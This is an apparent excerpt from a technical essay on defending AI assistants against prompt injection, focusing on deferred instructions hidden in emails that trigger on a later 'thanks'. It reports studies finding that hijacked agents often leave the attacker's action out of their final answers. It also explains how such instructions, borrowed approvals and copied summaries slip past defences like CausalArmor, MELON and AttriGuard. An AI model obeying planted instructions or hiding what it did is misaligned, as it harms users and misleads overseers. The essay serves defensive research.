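The conversation history gets the combined label of all its messages. Anything the model writes after reading the history gets that label too, because the software can't determine which parts of the history influenced the model. A policy then allows a consequential tool call only if the call's label is T. So far, this is the same as Rehberger's rule, except that the system refuses the call instead of asking the user about it.

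FIDES keeps untrusted data out of the conversation history. When a tool returns an email, the software stores the body in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the user asks the model to send the last three emails to a colleague on Slack, it can pass the variables along without reading the emails. The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from the user, so they remain trusted even though the emails are not.

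A summary is harder because some model has to read the email. FIDES gives the text to a second model that has no tools and stores its summary in another variable. If the planning model needs a fact to decide what to do next, it can ask the second model a question, such as whether any email asks for a meeting, and restrict the answer to yes or no. An answer that short can't carry an instruction about a window. The sender can still influence the answer, though, and could get a false meeting into the calendar by sending a convincing request.

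Costa and colleagues tested these designs in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| One label for the whole history | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

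The middle row can be used to estimate how often Rehberger's rule would interrupt people. When calls were refused once the history was untrusted, the agent could no longer do about half of the office tasks it could otherwise do and almost four fifths of the Slack tasks. If the system asked the user instead of refusing, most of those tasks would go ahead after at least one question. The estimate is rough because the policy on confidential data caused some of the refusals.

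FIDES recovered only part of the loss. Some failures were intended, such as refusing to follow a file's instructions to make a payment. In others, GPT-4o confused the variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the single-label agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are old, so a current one would probably do even better.

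The agent without a policy carried out 152 attacks, while the agents with a policy carried out none that broke it. However, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A developer labelling real mail and files can't count on that. FIDES without its policy checks let 21 attacks through, so hiding the data was not enough on its own.

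### Do the labels last until "thanks"?

Under FIDES's rules, the untrusted label carries over to later turns. Suppose the planning model has read the email about the window, perhaps because the user asked a detailed question about it. The conversation history is then labelled untrusted (U), and so is the model's answer. The user's "Thanks" is trusted (T), but combining it with the history gives T ⊔ U = U. The call to open the window is therefore untrusted, and the policy blocks it.

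Deleting the email wouldn't help the attacker, because the assistant's answer keeps its own label. If the application later had a model summarise the conversation to shorten it, the summary would be labelled U too. FIDES therefore handles the case where the assistant has repeated the planted instruction in its own message, which a rule that checks only tool output would miss. If the planning model never read the email or its summary, "thanks" has no instruction to trigger.

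This protection continues into the next turn only if the application passes the labels on. The procedure Costa and colleagues define for FIDES ends when the agent answers the user, and each of their tests was a single task with no further reply from the user. A developer who saved the conversation as plain text and reloaded it for the next message would lose the protection.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. A model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate policy layer then checks each tool call against the origin of the data it uses (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). A stranger's email can change a value the program handles, but it can't add a step. Unlike a simple permission to send email, the policy can also block an innocent-looking message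 because of where its contents came from.

This makes the agent slower and less able to complete ordinary tasks. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, ran CaMeL in AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.6% with no defence. In the runs with attacks, the agent took an average of 165 seconds per task instead of 11.

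CaMeL should be well suited to blocking deferred instructions, because a program written from the word "thanks" alone would contain no tool calls. But an assistant also has to understand replies such as "yes, the second one", so the planning model must see the assistant's previous answer, which may contain the planted instruction. CaMeL would then need a label on that answer, as FIDES does.

Existing comparisons don't test this. In the comparison by He and colleagues, CaMeL received one request at a time. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) left CaMeL out of their test with a simulated customer because they considered it unusable in a conversation.

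### Would the call happen without the email?

A counterfactual check tests whether untrusted text influenced a tool call, while a label shows only that it could have. Nassi and colleagues proposed the simplest version, which runs the request with and without the outside data and asks the user about any difference.

The user would also get a prompt for many honest requests, because they depend on outside data. An assistant can't reply to Anna's email without reading it, for example, so the two runs would differ.

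AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, checks each tool call an agent proposes before running it. A language model first rewrites the outside text to keep its facts but weaken its instructions, so that a command to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending it. The agent's model then chooses its next step again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten text. If it makes an equivalent call, AttriGuard runs the original one. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the difference is larger, or the agent makes no call, AttriGuard blocks the original.

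In AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped all four kinds of fixed attack, which had succeeded 16.9% of the time on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the defence. With AttriGuard, the agent completed more ordinary tasks on Gemini (67.4%, up from 57.6%) and slightly fewer on Llama 3.3 70B (54.4%, down from 59.8%). The agent took about three times as long with the defence as without it.

He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that adapted its text to the defence, with up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Against the best of the other defences they tested this way, it succeeded in 18 cases on Gemini and 15 on Llama. With only 61 cases, the attacker's true success rate against AttriGuard on Gemini could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. Every successful attack had the same goal, to make the agent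 visit a particular website, which the agent could mistake for a sensible part of the user's research.

None of these runs included a later user message that triggered an instruction, and AttriGuard may be weak in that case. In its comparison run, AttriGuard rewrites the tool results but keeps the assistant's earlier messages unchanged. If the assistant has copied "open the window when the user says thanks" into its summary, both runs will contain the unaltered instruction. Both may then open the window, in which case AttriGuard would allow the call.

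CausalArmor measures influence instead. When the agent proposes a privileged action Y, such as sending or writing something, the software removes one part X of the context C and estimates how much less likely the action becomes:

influence(X) = ln P(Y | C) − ln P(Y | C without X)

It does this for the user's request and for each tool result, using a smaller model to estimate the probabilities. By default, it raises an alarm if any tool result has more influence than the user's request. It then cleans that tool result, blanks out everything the agent wrote after reading it, and has the agent choose again. Blanking out those messages would remove an instruction the agent had copied into them, which AttriGuard would leave in place.

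But the alarm must trigger first, and it relies on the user having little influence over a malicious call. That holds when an injected instruction acts immediately, but a deferred instruction needs the user's reply, so removing the reply "thanks" prevents the call just as removing the email does. The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the problem.

| Instruction | P(call), full context | P(call), email removed | P(call), user's message removed | Email's influence | User's influence | Alarm? |
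|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 60% | 0.6% | 60% | 4.6 | 0 | Yes |
| Deferred | 60% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4.6 | 4.6 | No, a tie |
| Deferred and copied into the summary | 60% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.7 | 4.6 | No |

Because of the copy, the instruction survives even when the software removes the email. A stricter threshold would catch the tie, but it would also clean more harmless text. The example also assumes that the software treats "thanks" as the user's request. If it used the original request for a summary instead, the email would have more influence than the user, and the alarm should go off.

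The same problem is easier to see in MELON, an older defence that both teams used for comparison. MELON reruns a step without the user's request and flags any tool call that still happens. A call that waits for the user to say "thanks" wouldn't happen in that run, so MELON wouldn't flag it.

The comparison that Nassi and colleagues proposed tests only whether the call depends on outside data, so it doesn't matter that the call also depends on the user. This makes the older, cruder idea better for deferred instructions, provided the software also removes what the assistant wrote after reading the data.

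In Kim and colleagues' own tests of CausalArmor, an average of 0.29% of attacks succeeded across the models and attacks in AgentDojo. They also used DoomArena, in which an online shop's agent talks to a simulated customer while an attacking model follows the conversation and plants text in the product catalogue. On Gemini 3 Pro, 88.9% of these attacks succeeded without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 38% longer.

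DoomArena is the closest of these tests to a real conversation because the attack can unfold over several messages. Kim and colleagues report that CausalArmor withstood instructions split across turns. Neither result isolates an instruction that waits for the customer's next reply, so these results don't show whether the tie in the table occurs in practice.

He et al. suggest asking the user about a suspicious call instead of blocking it, to limit the damage from false alarms. This would work well with Rehberger's rule. Of the six prompts in the session above, only "send it" concerns an action that depends on the email, so a perfect check would leave only that prompt.

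### A confirmation that a borrowed "yes" can't satisfy

To be reliable, any remaining confirmation prompt must collect approval outside the conversation and ask a question the attacker can't influence. SafeBreach got Gemini to open a window with a "yes" that the user had meant for a different question, because Gemini accepted approval in the conversation and the attacker could influence what it asked.

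Software outside the model should write the approval request from the details of the tool call. A request such as "Open the living room window" is specific enough, but a request to send an email should give the full address and not just a name, because the planted text may have supplied the address for "Anna". The approval should cover only that one call with those details, so the software has to ask again if the model then changes the recipient.

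The request also has to appear somewhere the model can't write, such as a separate dialog, and only an answer given there should count. If d(c) is the description that the software produces for call c, the rule is:

run c if and only if the user approves d(c) in the dialog that shows d(c)

Replying "thanks" or "yes" in the chat then approves nothing, whatever the assistant has just said, so there is no need to work out which part of a long answer the user had read or heard.

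Voice is harder because a driver can't press a button. The phone could stop the conversation, speak a fixed sentence that names the action, and accept only a reply that also names it, such as "open the window". A "yes" to some other question wouldn't match. This would be slower than accepting a plain "yes", which matters less if the phone seldom needs to ask.

Even a perfect dialog can show a harmful action that the user believes is correct. If a forged invoice contains the attacker's account number, the user will see what looks like a payment to the right supplier and may not check the digits. Labels would help. FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message, and a dialog could use the same labels to warn that the account number came from an email.

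### Approval fatigue and actions that leave no trace

Costa and colleagues cite confirmation fatigue as a reason to prefer automatic checks, and OpenAI gives a similar warning in its *Model Spec*, but neither measured it. At six prompts a session, as in the session above, a user who runs five sessions a day would approve 150 harmless actions in a working week. After several such weeks, the user may well approve a planted action without checking it, but it is unknown how many people would.

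There is better evidence on whether an assistant's answer would alert the user after an attack. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) tested 949 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo and checked whether the agent's final answer mentioned the attacker's action. The table gives their results for the benchmark's standard attack, with no defence in place.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Succeeded without a mention in the answer | Share of successes left unmentioned |
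|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 50% |

In at least half of the successful attacks on each model, the user therefore received an answer that looked normal. Whether the agent mentioned the attacker's task depended largely on what it did last. If it returned to the user's task afterwards, its answer was usually about that task.

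A language model judged the answers, and Lee and colleagues found that its judgements agreed well with human ones on a sample. They did not study real users, who might miss an action that the answer mentions or later discover one it leaves out. The tests also covered only single requests. When the user just replies "thanks", the agent has no other task to return to, so it might report the attacker's action more often, or it might say "you're welcome" without mentioning the action.

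### Countdowns, notices and undo

The model's answer is an unreliable record of what the assistant did, so the software should report actions itself. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users about every operation the assistant carries out and giving them a button to reverse it. For example, if the assistant opens the windows, the notice should have a button that closes them.

That works for windows, lights and a deleted calendar event, but not for a video stream that someone has already watched or meeting titles that have reached an attacker's server. Whether it works for money depends on the bank. Even where it fails, a notice is still useful because the user can end the call or change a password.

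For actions that can't be reversed, a delay beforehand protects the user better than a button shown afterwards. Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort. The action goes ahead if the user doesn't respond, and someone who has just said "thanks" may not be looking at the screen. A confirmation dialog is safer in that case because nothing happens until the user answers.

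Users can also switch off tools they don't need, which works regardless of what the attacker writes. Nassi and colleagues encourage this but don't want security to depend on it, since most users aren't security experts and may not understand the permissions they have granted.

### How much the combined defences would help

Nassi and colleagues estimated that their main defences together would reduce the risk of all 14 scenarios to between very low and medium. The estimate excluded countdowns, notices and undo.

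| Remaining risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Medium | Streaming video, opening windows, leaking emails, leaking meeting titles, phishing, worm |
| Low | Abusive text, boiler, lights, locating the user |
| Very low | False memory, spam, deleting or adding events, downloading a file |

Nassi and colleagues based the ratings on their guess at how hard a bypass would be. They didn't build the defences or attack them.

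The result is also sensitive to small changes, because the likelihood of 1.17 is so close to the limit of 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores behind it would give

8 / 6 = 1.33,

which is "moderately likely". The six medium risks would then all be high.

Every scenario received the same scores, although the defences differ by type of attack. Nassi and colleagues list five defences against an attack that starts another agent, such as the one that opened the windows, including a policy against starting agents after a tool has brought in outside data. They don't specify how long the policy applies. It would be as strict as Rehberger's rule if it lasted for the rest of the conversation, but if it lasted only for the rest of the turn, an instruction that waits for the user to say "thanks" would get around it.

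The only defence listed against unwanted calendar changes is to ask the user for confirmation whenever an agent uses more than one tool in a single run of the model. A deferred instruction avoids this check by waiting for the user's next reply.
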